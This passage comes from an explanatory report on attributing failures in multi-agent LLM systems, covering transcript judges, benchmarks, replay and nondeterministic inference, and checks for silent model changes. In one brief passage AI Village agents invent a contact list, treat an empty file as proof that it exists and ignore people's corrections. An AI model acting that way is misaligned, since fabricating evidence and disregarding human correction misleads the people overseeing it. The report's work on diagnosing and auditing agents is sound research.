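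| DCFA (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-671B | Automatically generated | Yes | not reported | 53.2% |
| DCFA (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Hand-crafted | Yes | not reported | 24.1% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | All 184 | None listed | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the models differ and some methods were scored on only part of the benchmark. AgentLocate trained on half of Who&When and was tested on 40% of it. The hand-crafted samples are also small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for them are all multiples of 1/28, so one run probably changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. AgentLocate's step accuracy on these runs rose from 16.7% to 37.5% when it read one step at a time, apparently a difference of only five runs.

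Even so, a strong model with ordinary instructions seems to do about as well on short runs as DCFA did with an older model and access to the correct answer. The extra structure still helps when the model stays the same. GLM-5.2 found the right step in 17.9% of runs when it read the whole transcript without that structure, and in 52.7% with DeFA.

Long runs remain difficult, and DeFA's step accuracy was only 17.2% on the longest group, with 33 to 130 steps. Deng and colleagues also counted how often each method came within three steps of the correct step. DeFA did so 71.7% of the time and plain reading 68.5%, so DeFA's advantage lies almost entirely in finding the exact step. This measure is generous for short runs, because a window of three steps either way can cover seven steps of a nine-step run.

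Some published gains may be hard to repeat. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained to find decisive steps, that outperformed much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, AgenTracer found the right step in at most 12% of the automatically generated runs. Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild AgenTracer, FAMAS and two other methods that had no usable public code, but could not match the published results for any of them.

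### Planted errors

Human experts chose which steps to label in Who&When, and they could be wrong. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses a form of fault injection instead. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, plants an error there and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the same data, the pipeline keeps the run only if the planted error turned success into failure. The decisive step is then known in advance. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

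Judges score much higher on these runs. On a sample of 300 text runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the right step in 80.3% of cases and the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs that counted for that measure. But GLM-5.2 already found the right step in 69.7% of the sample by reading the whole transcript at once, compared with 17.9% on Who&When, so the benchmark must account for most of the difference. One likely reason is that the runs are shorter. Deng and colleagues treat six to eight steps as an intermediate length in *Who&When Pro*, compared with 11 to 32 in Who&When.

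A planted error can also leave a pattern in the transcript that gives away its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in runs from ALFAgent, one of the frameworks in *Who&When Pro*, the agent writes no reasoning after the faulty step. A program that always chooses the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time. Small judges trained on these labels learned this shortcut and scored at least 99.7%, beating GPT-4.1 by 41 points. Adding some task-related reasoning after the faulty step lowered the trained judges' scores by between 31 and 99 points.

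Deng and colleagues did not train their models on these labels, so there is no direct evidence that DeFA relied on the same cue. Still, a score of 80% on planted errors is weak evidence that it would score 80% on errors agents make themselves.

### What a judge loses without the inputs

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but omit some of what they read, which may include instructions, earlier messages or search results. Chen and colleagues went through the 184 runs and concluded that at least 21% could not be reliably diagnosed from such logs.

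They built TraceElephant, published in April 2026, to measure what the missing information is worth. A program placed between the agents and their language model recorded every request and reply, along with the tool results it could observe. The researchers collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed:

| System | How it works | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team of agents for each task | 85 |
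| Magentic-One | A coordinator directs a fixed team | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | A single agent repairs software with tools | 44 |

For SWE-Agent, parts such as the planner count as separate agents.

Three experienced developers labelled the failures independently, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Since experts with complete records disagreed about the step fairly often, some of a judge's "wrong" answers may be defensible.

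In the main experiment, the judge was GPT-4o with tools for looking up individual steps. The researchers gave it the correct answer to each task or, for software repairs, the test results. They then removed the inputs, the metadata or both. The metadata include the task, the agents' configuration and the design of the system.

| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.66 | 0.30 |
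| Without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.54 | 0.17 |

With the complete record, the judge found the right step 76% more often than without inputs and metadata, and the right agent 22% more often. Giving the judge the correct answer mattered less. With the complete record but not the answer, it scored 0.59 and 0.26. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these gaps are more informative than the scores.

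Inputs let a judge distinguish an agent that ignored a fact from one that never received it. If the record shows only that X's agent returned PS-4417, a judge can't tell whether the assistant left out the pump's serial number. The judge still has a better chance of naming the right agent, because roles and the general course of the run provide other clues.

The manufacturer's record of X differs from all four versions in the experiment. Even the least detailed version contains every agent's output at every step, including intermediate searches and drafts. X's agent may have taken 20 steps, but the manufacturer has only the output of the last one. However, the manufacturer knows exactly what it sent to X, which is the kind of information whose absence reduced the judge's accuracy most, and it can keep a complete record of its own assistant. The table doesn't show how accurate a judge would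 be here. At best, the judge could identify X's answer as the faulty step, because the transcript doesn't include the steps inside X.

### Causes or correlates?

One possible objection to transcript judges is that they find correlates of failure rather than its cause. A decisive step is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but a judge reads a single run and never makes the correction. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their judge only approximates this definition by reasoning about the log. DCFA follows the definition more closely in form, but a language model supplies both the corrections and their imagined results.

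There is good evidence that judges tend to place the fault where an error becomes visible. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the agents that judges most often blamed wrongly included checkers and web agents, which tend to act when another agent's mistake comes to light. These agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so part of the bias may be a sensible guess. Chen and colleagues found further evidence in Magentic-One's runs, where step accuracy was 52% when the decisive step was in the last third of the run and 8% when it was in the first. In the purchasing case, a judge might well choose the checker or Y's agent even under the definition that makes X responsible.

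A judge may also have to blame an agent when none is at fault. AgentLocate's standard instructions require the judge to choose one agent even if none made an obvious mistake. If the employee had asked for a seal for the wrong pump, every agent could have done its job correctly and the judge would still name one of them.

A convincing explanation is also little protection against a wrong verdict. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges on deciding whether an agent or a defective task caused a failure. The best judge, which could run the code, agreed with human experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with one another. Weaker models blamed the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent.

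A model's internal activity may identify the faulty step better than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to pick out the step from that activity. For a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the automatically generated runs, compared with 14.3% for prompting with the best instructions. But the probes were trained on the benchmark's own labels, so they could have picked up its regularities, much as the judges trained on ALFAgent did. They were also tested only on small models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

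Defenders of transcript judges can accept much of this and still argue that a judge only has to suggest a hypothesis, quickly and with little computation, for an engineer to test. Wang and colleagues found that one reading of a transcript took about 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while DCFA took about five minutes and 32,000 tokens. FAMAS needed 105 minutes per failure. The single reading found the right step in only 12% of runs, but newer models are right far more often and take an engineer little more effort to use.

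A shortlist suits this purpose better than a single name. DeFA's final choice matched the labelled step in 52.7% of runs, but its candidates included that step in 83.2%. Even an imperfect diagnosis can be useful. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the written instructions of spreadsheet agents, the agents solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of a new set of tasks than when the revisions were based on the original diagnostic method.

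The reply depends on somebody testing the hypothesis, which is sometimes easy. If a judge's shortlist contained X's answer and the checker's approval, the manufacturer could look up the pump in the manual and confirm that both were wrong. But the manual would not show whether clearer instructions would have led the checker to reject PS-4417. An engineer would have to change the instructions and run the step again to find out.

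## Testing a suspected cause by replay

Replay means restoring an earlier state of a run and executing it again from there. It lets an engineer test a suspected cause by changing it, while a judge reading the transcript can only guess. For example, an engineer who suspects the checker's instructions can restore the run to just before the checker read PS-4417, improve the instructions and let the agents continue. If the checker now rejects the part, the instructions probably mattered.

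Replay depends on records made during the original run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) borrows the method from debuggers for ordinary software. The program logs every unpredictable input, such as a random number or a web page. The rest of its code always does the same thing with the same inputs, so it can run again. In an agent, the language model's answers are the main unpredictable input, and the software logs those too.

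A test of the checker might go like this:

1. The engineer restores the assistant and its databases to their state before the purchase.
2. The software plays back the assistant's question and X's recorded answer, without contacting X.
3. The engineer changes the checker's instructions.
4. The checker's model reads PS-4417 under the new instructions and gives a new answer.
5. The agents continue from there, with a simulated version of Y's agent so that nobody buys another seal.

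Steps 2 and 4 are different operations. Playing back a recorded answer takes almost no computation and always gives the same result, but the answer is valid only for the question that produced it. If the checker rejects PS-4417, the assistant may send X a new question, which has no recorded reply. From the first change onwards, the software usually has to query the models again, and their answers may differ from the earlier ones.

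### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

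The cause is a combination of rounding and shared servers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and its fastest routines group additions differently depending on the batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a caller can't see or control. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

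After the first mismatched token, the answers diverge because the model builds on its own text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers a small Llama model produced one at a time with its answers to the same requests on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first mismatch, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

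Thinking Machines Lab also published a set of routines that fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test.

The slowdown from making models deterministic has since shrunk. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program companies use to run models on their own servers. The mode was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. It also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so even answers at higher temperatures can be repeated. Gond and colleagues found that one request in this mode could slow down all the others on the same server, and cut total output by 56%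 in a test with 11 requests. Their own system generates every answer the fast way, then recomputes the tokens only for requests that need to be repeatable and rolls back if it finds a mismatch.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that load can change a model's answers as well as its wording. On standard SGLang, changing only the load changed the answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The paper's method, the newest, prevents this and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. A company that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers with little slowdown, as long as it keeps the same model, software, hardware and settings.

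A company that calls another company's model usually can't replay a call exactly, because hosted services don't guarantee identical answers (*GYROval*, 2026). Some hosted models no longer accept a temperature setting. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject it, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the same of Claude Opus 5. A caller may not notice that the setting isn't working. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the OpenRouter gateway accepts a temperature of zero for OpenAI's reasoning models, although it has no effect on them.

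### The last step that could have saved the run

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, doesn't need identical answers. It runs the agents forward many times from the same point and compares how often they fail. An engineer can intervene on a step in five ways:

- let the agent decide again
- force it to take a particular action
- replace the result it got from a tool
- edit the history it reads
- use a different model from that step onwards

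The first of these, resampling, changes nothing except that the agent makes a fresh decision at one step. The software keeps all earlier steps as recorded, has the agent redo that step, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this K times.

Suppose X gave the manufacturer enough access to do this with K = 20, and the results for the wrong seal were these:

| Resampled step | Bad outcomes | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
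|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant asks X | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.22–0.61 |
| 2. X's agent answers | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.26–0.66 |
| 3. The checker approves | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.84–1 |

The Wilson interval is a range of plausible values for the true share. If *p* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2K ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/K + *z*²/4K²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/K)

For step 2, this gives (0.546 ± 0.238) ÷ 1.192, or 0.26 to 0.66.

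Resampling step 1 gives the lowest share of failures, but this doesn't show that step 1 is the most important step, because resampling it also makes X's agent answer again. The original question may have been good, and the purchase may have succeeded only because X's agent got a second try. Resampling any step before the crucial one will show an effect for the same reason.

Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step that still has a clear effect. Here that is step 2. A new decision by X's agent rescued the purchase about half the time, while a new decision by the checker never did in 20 attempts.

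All 20 attempts at step 3 failed, but the interval still allows a true rescue rate of up to 16%. With 100 failures in 100 attempts, the limit would be about 4%. To avoid taking one lucky run as proof of an effect, Shah calculates a second interval for the change from the original outcome by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 20 results at random from the 20 observed, with repeats allowed. If only one of the 20 runs had succeeded, about 36% of these draws would contain no success, and the interval would include zero. With a standard 95% interval, at least four runs have to succeed for the step to count as having an effect.

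The rule resembles Chen and colleagues' definition, which is based on the point where failure becomes inevitable. If the checker had caught the error in 10 of the 20 runs, the rule would have selected the checker's approval, even though X's agent had still supplied the wrong number.

Resampling also misses faults that occur in every run. If X's agent reads the old catalogue every time, it will return PS-4417 in all 20 runs, and so will every run that starts from the assistant's question. No step will show an effect, although X's agent is plainly at fault. The engineer then has to use another intervention, such as replacing the catalogue page or forcing the right answer.

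### When two steps share the blame

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose the purchase fails only if the assistant leaves out the pump's serial number and X's agent doesn't ask for it, and that each makes its mistake 30% of the time, independently of the other. Both did so in the original run. The chance of failure then depends on which of the two decisions the engineer keeps as recorded:

| Decisions kept | Chance of failure |
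|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Either one | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The two mistakes together raise the chance of failure by 0.91, but testing one step at a time gives too large a total, 1.61. Resampling the second step lowers the chance by 0.70, and resampling the first, which also reruns the second decision, lowers it by 0.91.

Causal Agent Replay divides the 0.91 using Shapley values, as Budhathoki and colleagues do to divide the blame for a delay. Keeping the assistant's mistake first raises the chance by 0.21 (from 0.09 to 0.30), and keeping it second raises the chance by 0.70 (from 0.30 to 1), for an average of 0.455. The same calculation gives X's agent 0.455, so the two share the blame equally.

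Shah tested the software on an artificial model with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. The software estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps, for a total of 0.909. It also found the crucial step in a second artificial model. These tests show that the calculations work on problems with known answers, but Shah did not measure accuracy on failures of real agents, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

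### Judging a diagnosis by whether the repair works

Researchers have tried two other methods on failures of working agents. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the kind of diagnosis that a transcript judge produces as a hypothesis. It divides a failed run into trials, each beginning with a new plan, and uses a language model to name a likely mistake in each trial. It then rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or one of its instructions, restores the state saved at that point and runs the agents forward three times.

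After these edits, 17.6% of runs succeeded on the research tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on a set of easier research tasks and 49% on school mathematics problems. Two simpler methods, which criticised and revised only the final answer, fixed none of the 26 failed cases the researchers tried them on.

A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the agents may not have followed the new instruction. DoVer counts a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts it as refuted if at least two runs follow the instruction but make little or no progress. The research tasks gave these results:

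| Tasks | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

One refuted hypothesis was that a web agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the web agent received a new instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

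Some of DoVer's successes may have nothing to do with the diagnosis, because agents behave differently from run to run and a failed run may succeed on a second try without any help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses this with the equivalent of a placebo in a medical trial.

One study built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 failed agent runs, each on a task the agent failed repeatedly. A second model reads the whole run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every recorded result comes out the same, character for character, and runs the agent forward five times from the new action. As a placebo, it also runs the agent forward five times from the original action. The score is the difference in success rate between the new action and the original.

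In one run, the agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was incomplete. Four of the 13 models tested made these proposals:

| Model | Step | Replacement | Successes | Successes with placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
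| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last row shows why the placebo is needed. The agent usually sent a proper email on its second try when left alone at step 42, and the "repair" broke a refund that had been correct. With only five runs on each side, a single score can easily be off by 20 points or more, so the averages are more reliable.

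Across the 62 runs, Grok 4.7 had the highest average, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63, but Canale and Soulis found no statistically significant difference between any two of the 13 models after correcting for the number of comparisons. As a placebo, they also replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, and the agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time. DoVer's edits succeeded about as often on its easier research tasks. The tasks and agents were different, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but a success rate without a placebo is weak evidence for a diagnosis.

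Changing a step can also repair a run even when that step wasn't the original cause of the failure. In the purchasing case, replacing the checker's approval with a rejection might save the purchase every time and get a high score, even though X's agent made the first mistake.

Scoring by repair avoids the disputes over labels that affect transcript benchmarks. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the labelled runs in Who&When and considered the labels uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several plans and made a separate mistake in each. Scoring replay against such labels may understate its benefit. When Chen and colleagues let their judge rerun suspected steps, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more of the 220 runs, and its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

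### Checking the replay itself

All these results depend on the restored state being identical to the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and continued from it with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored data were identical to the saved data in every case.

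The continuations still often differed. When tools failed 5% of the time, nine of the 24 restored runs took a different course from the original, and at a failure rate of 20%, 20 of the 24 did. The saved state had left out only the position in the fixed sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. The original run had already used some of those numbers, but the restored run started again from the beginning of the sequence. After the researchers saved and restored the position as well, all 24 runs matched.

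Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed this. In all 24 cases, five copies restored from the same state agreed, because they all started from the top of the deck. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the program retried each tool until it worked, so the result never changed. An agent that gave up after one failed call might have ended differently, but the experiment did not test that.

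Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that researchers should publish a replay certificate with their results, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing is changed. They found no such measurement in any of several methods they name that rerun agents from an earlier point, including Causal Agent Replay and DoVer.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, asked how often old failures can be replayed at all. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as a phone and a music player, and ran the recorded actions again without any language model. Under the strictest test, the printed outputs, the changes to the databases and the final verdict all had to match in two separate attempts:

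| What had to match | Ordinary settings | Random numbers reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the mismatches were trivial. In 25 runs, the first difference was the expiry time of a login token (a code that proves a user has logged in), and 24 of those runs still ended with the right databases and verdict. However, a language model reads such outputs, and even a trivial change in the text could change what it does.

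A replay can also pass every test and still contain a hidden error. In one case, two versions of a replay produced matching outputs, databases and verdicts, although one gave every login the same token and the other used 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then added further actions, including a logout that cancelled the current token. In the first version, this also cancelled the first login's token, because the logins shared one, so an attempt to create a playlist with that token failed, while the same attempt succeeded in the second version. An engineer who started a test from that point could have mistaken this difference for an effect of the change being tested.

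### Does every diagnosis need a replay?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims part of an agent's history caused its failure must test the claim by running the agent again with that part changed. Their reason is that transcript judges, as noted earlier, may find only correlates of failure. Few researchers run such a test. When two language models reviewed 41 papers on agent failures, one found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

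The main objection to replay is the number of runs it needs. The 62 failures in ReplayRCA average 66 steps, so applying five interventions to every step, with 20 runs each, would take 6,600 partial runs for an average failure. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) propose predicting what the replays would find. As a one-time step, they replayed a large collection of traces, removing one event at a time to see how much changed, and trained a small program to recognise the events that mattered. The program uses 13 features, such as how many later steps depend on an event and how uncertain the agent seemed.

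On kinds of trace it had not seen in training, the program's five suggestions captured 93% of the most influential events, compared with 73% for a simpler formula. It runs in milliseconds and doesn't call a language model. Influence, though, meant the effect of removing an event from a trace that the researchers had converted for replay, and an event can have a large effect without being a mistake. For example, removing X's answer would change the purchase completely even if the answer had been right.

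The two positions overlap. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a predictor that researchers had validated on a representative set of real interventions, and Cha and colleagues recommend using theirs to choose which steps to replay when the number of replays is limited. An engineer could let such a predictor, or a transcript judge, pick five steps out of 66 and then replay only those. The manufacturer couldn't train a predictor for the steps inside X's agent, because it would first need to replay those steps, which it can't do.

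### What a vendor would have to supply

Replay can aim at either of two standards. Exact replay reproduces a run step for step, so that any difference after an edit must come from the edit. Statistical replay only has to reproduce the original mix of outcomes, and the engineer compares success rates with and without the edit. They make different demands:

| | Exact replay | Statistical replay |
|---|---|---|
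| Saved state | Complete, including random numbers | Everything that affects the chance of success |
| Model | Same version, on software and hardware that repeat its answers | Same version and settings |
| Side effects | Reversible or simulated | Reversible or simulated, for every repetition |
| Number of runs | One with the edit and one without | Dozens or hundreds of each |

Twenty runs were enough to distinguish a failure rate of 45% from one of 100%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, an engineer would need more than 400 runs with the edit and as many without it.

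The manufacturer can do part of this without X. Because it has recorded X's answer, it can replay PS-4417 to the checker repeatedly and test any later step, at least until an agent needs to ask X something new. Testing an earlier step, such as the assistant's question, requires X's agent to run again, and testing a step inside X's agent requires X to restore that agent's state.

For the wrong seal, that state would include the catalogue as it was on the day of the purchase, anything the agent remembered from earlier jobs and the messages it had exchanged so far. X could keep all of this on its own machines and either let the manufacturer restart the job from a chosen step or run the test itself and report the result. But X would first have to build a way to save the state and restart from it. Ma and colleagues found that adding saved states took considerable work, even with frameworks whose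 code they could change. They also could not use the published logs of earlier failures, because messages alone were not enough to restart a run.

A fixed model version may be the hardest thing for X to promise, since X may rent its model from another company. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) describes a comparison of five models in September 2026. One vendor replaced its main model on the day of the test, and the host of another model had withdrawn it before the test began. If a wrong seal arrives a few days after the order, the model could easily have changed in between. If X ran a model from downloaded weights, it could keep the old version, and with a system like Detent it could also make the answers repeatable.

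Side effects matter less for X's agent, which mostly reads, than for Y's, which spends money. Shah excludes tools with real side effects, and the shop in ReplayRCA exists only in software. To continue a replay past the checker, the engineer would need Y to offer a test mode in which its agent behaves as usual but its orders and payments don't go through. The test mode would also need the original day's stock and prices. Otherwise, the agent might find the part out of stock and order a substitute, and the engineer would be testing a different purchase.

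## Diagnosing a vendor's agent from its inputs and outputs

If X offers neither saved states nor a test mode, the manufacturer has only its boundary record, since A2A doesn't require X to share more. The manufacturer can usually use that record to find the hop where the wrong part number first appeared, and can repeat the question to estimate how often X makes the mistake, but finding out why X made it is much harder.

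### Four checks

An investigator at the manufacturer can work through four checks:

1. See whether the error was already in the question.
2. Compare the answer with a source that doesn't depend on X.
3. See whether a later agent should have caught the error.
4. Ask X the same question again.

For the first check, the investigator compares the assistant's question with the employee's request and the pump's nameplate. If the assistant described the wrong pump, X may have answered correctly. If the assistant left out a detail, it is less clear who is at fault, because X's agent could have asked for it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that passes on a travel request without the departure airport or the class of seat. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Reid and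 colleagues recommend a form with fixed fields, so that the booking agent can detect missing details. Even with a form, two companies may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently.

The pump's manual is a good source for checking the answer, and a better one than a second AI agent, which may make the same mistake as the first. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two research agents may also read the same catalogue and repeat its errors.

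Once the investigator knows that the right part is PS-4471, the saved messages and the supplier's invoice show where the number went wrong:

| Question to X | X's answer | Order sent to Y | Part shipped | Where the error entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump | PS-4417 | PS-4417 | PS-4417 | The assistant or the employee |
| Correct and complete | PS-4417 | PS-4417 | PS-4417 | X's hop |
| Correct and complete | PS-4471 | PS-4417 | PS-4417 | The assistant |
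| Correct and complete | PS-4471 | PS-4471 | PS-4417 | Y's hop or the supplier |

X's hop includes everything between the question and the answer, such as the catalogue and any other company to which X passed the job.

Checking the later agents helps establish who is responsible and what to repair, not where the error began. If the manufacturer had a checker, it missed the error, and Chen and colleagues would put the checker at fault. If the manufacturer had no checker, it has found a gap in its own system. A checker's approval is also weak evidence that X was right. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

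### How often to repeat the question

Repeating the question shows whether X's mistake is constant, frequent or rare, but rare mistakes take many calls to find. Suppose X's agent gives the wrong number in 5% of runs. The chance that the manufacturer gets 20 correct answers in 20 calls is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and it might then conclude that nothing was wrong.

| Calls | Chance of at least one error if the true rate is 5% | Highest error rate still plausible if no errors occur |
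|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

The last column is a one-sided 95% limit.

The manufacturer can also change the question, which is the one intervention on X's agent that needs no help from X. For example, it could send the original question many times, and a version with the pump's serial number equally often. If the error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p*, the number of calls needed for each version is roughly

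*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For rates of 5% and 15%, the formula gives (0.83 + 0.35)² ÷ 0.1², or about 140 calls per version.

At 40 seconds each, 280 calls would take about three hours if run one after another. A program can mark the answers because the right one is already known. If X charged €1 per answer, the test would cost €280, which is more than the employee was allowed to spend on the seal. But for a company that places 300 orders a day, an error rate of 15% instead of 5% means 30 more wrong parts a day, so the test could quickly save more than it cost.

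The manufacturer should alternate the original and new questions. If it sent all the original ones on Monday and all the new ones on Tuesday, an overnight change at X could look like an effect of the serial number.

### What can spoil a repeat

Even with enough calls, the repeats may not reproduce the conditions of the original purchase. X may have since replaced its language model, and the answers would then come from a different agent.

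X's agent may also remember earlier calls. If it reuses its previous answer instead of searching the catalogue again, 20 identical answers are little better evidence than one. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Asking these agents about the list 20 times would probably have produced consistent but wrong answers.

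Live data cause the opposite problem. If the catalogue's owner corrected the pump's entry on Wednesday, X's agent may answer correctly every time on Thursday, even if it was wrong on Monday, when the assistant asked.

The order to Y is too risky to repeat at all, because it can't simply be undone. Reid and colleagues point out that reversing a commitment to another organisation requires that organisation's cooperation, a dispute process or a court, all of which work at human speed.

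### Detecting silent model changes

Researchers have developed cheap ways to detect changes to a model through its API, the interface other programs use to call it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs return along with the answer. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logarithms of these probabilities. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the program compares averages over many calls.

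The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter gateway return token probabilities, so they developed a method that needs only the answers. It looks for "border inputs", short prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input produces different ones on different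 runs. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie.

The method tests five border inputs three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, all three calls for an input return the same token 25% of the time. This would happen by chance for all five inputs only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), so seeing it strongly suggests a change.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs. The comparison can reveal that a provider has served the wrong model from the start, which the other two methods can't do because they only compare an endpoint with its own past. The test also avoids queries that a dishonest provider could easily recognise and answer with the genuine model.

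| Method | What the tester needs | Accuracy on small changes | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Answers at or near temperature zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Rank-based test | A copy of the genuine model | not comparable | not comparable |

Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The two scores come from different sets of models. Both costs use the price of GPT-4.1.

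In a live test of the border-input method, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

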